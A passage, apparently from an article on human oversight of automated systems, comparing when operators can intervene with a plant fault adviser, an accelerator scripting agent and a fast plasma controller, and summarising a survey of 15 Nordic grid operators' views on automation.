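| Adviser at the simulated plant | Detects faults and recommends steps | Whether to follow the advice | During the fault, within minutes |
| Agent at the accelerator | Reads data and writes scripts | Whether a script may change settings | Before it runs, with no deadline |

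"Human in the loop" could describe all three, but the agent's operator can think for as long as necessary, while nobody can correct the plasma controller during its 200 milliseconds. As with other fast processes, people can control it only through limits they set beforehand, which depends on engineers foreseeing the conditions in which the controller will fail.

Few studies have asked operators what they think of these changes. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that balancing supply and demand took more active work as generation became more variable. They saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from past experience with outdated systems and too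 many tools.

Fifteen people are too few to represent the region's operators. Even if all 15 had agreed on a point, nearly a fifth of their colleagues might disagree. But a grid company can easily ask its own staff the same questions before it adds another screen.
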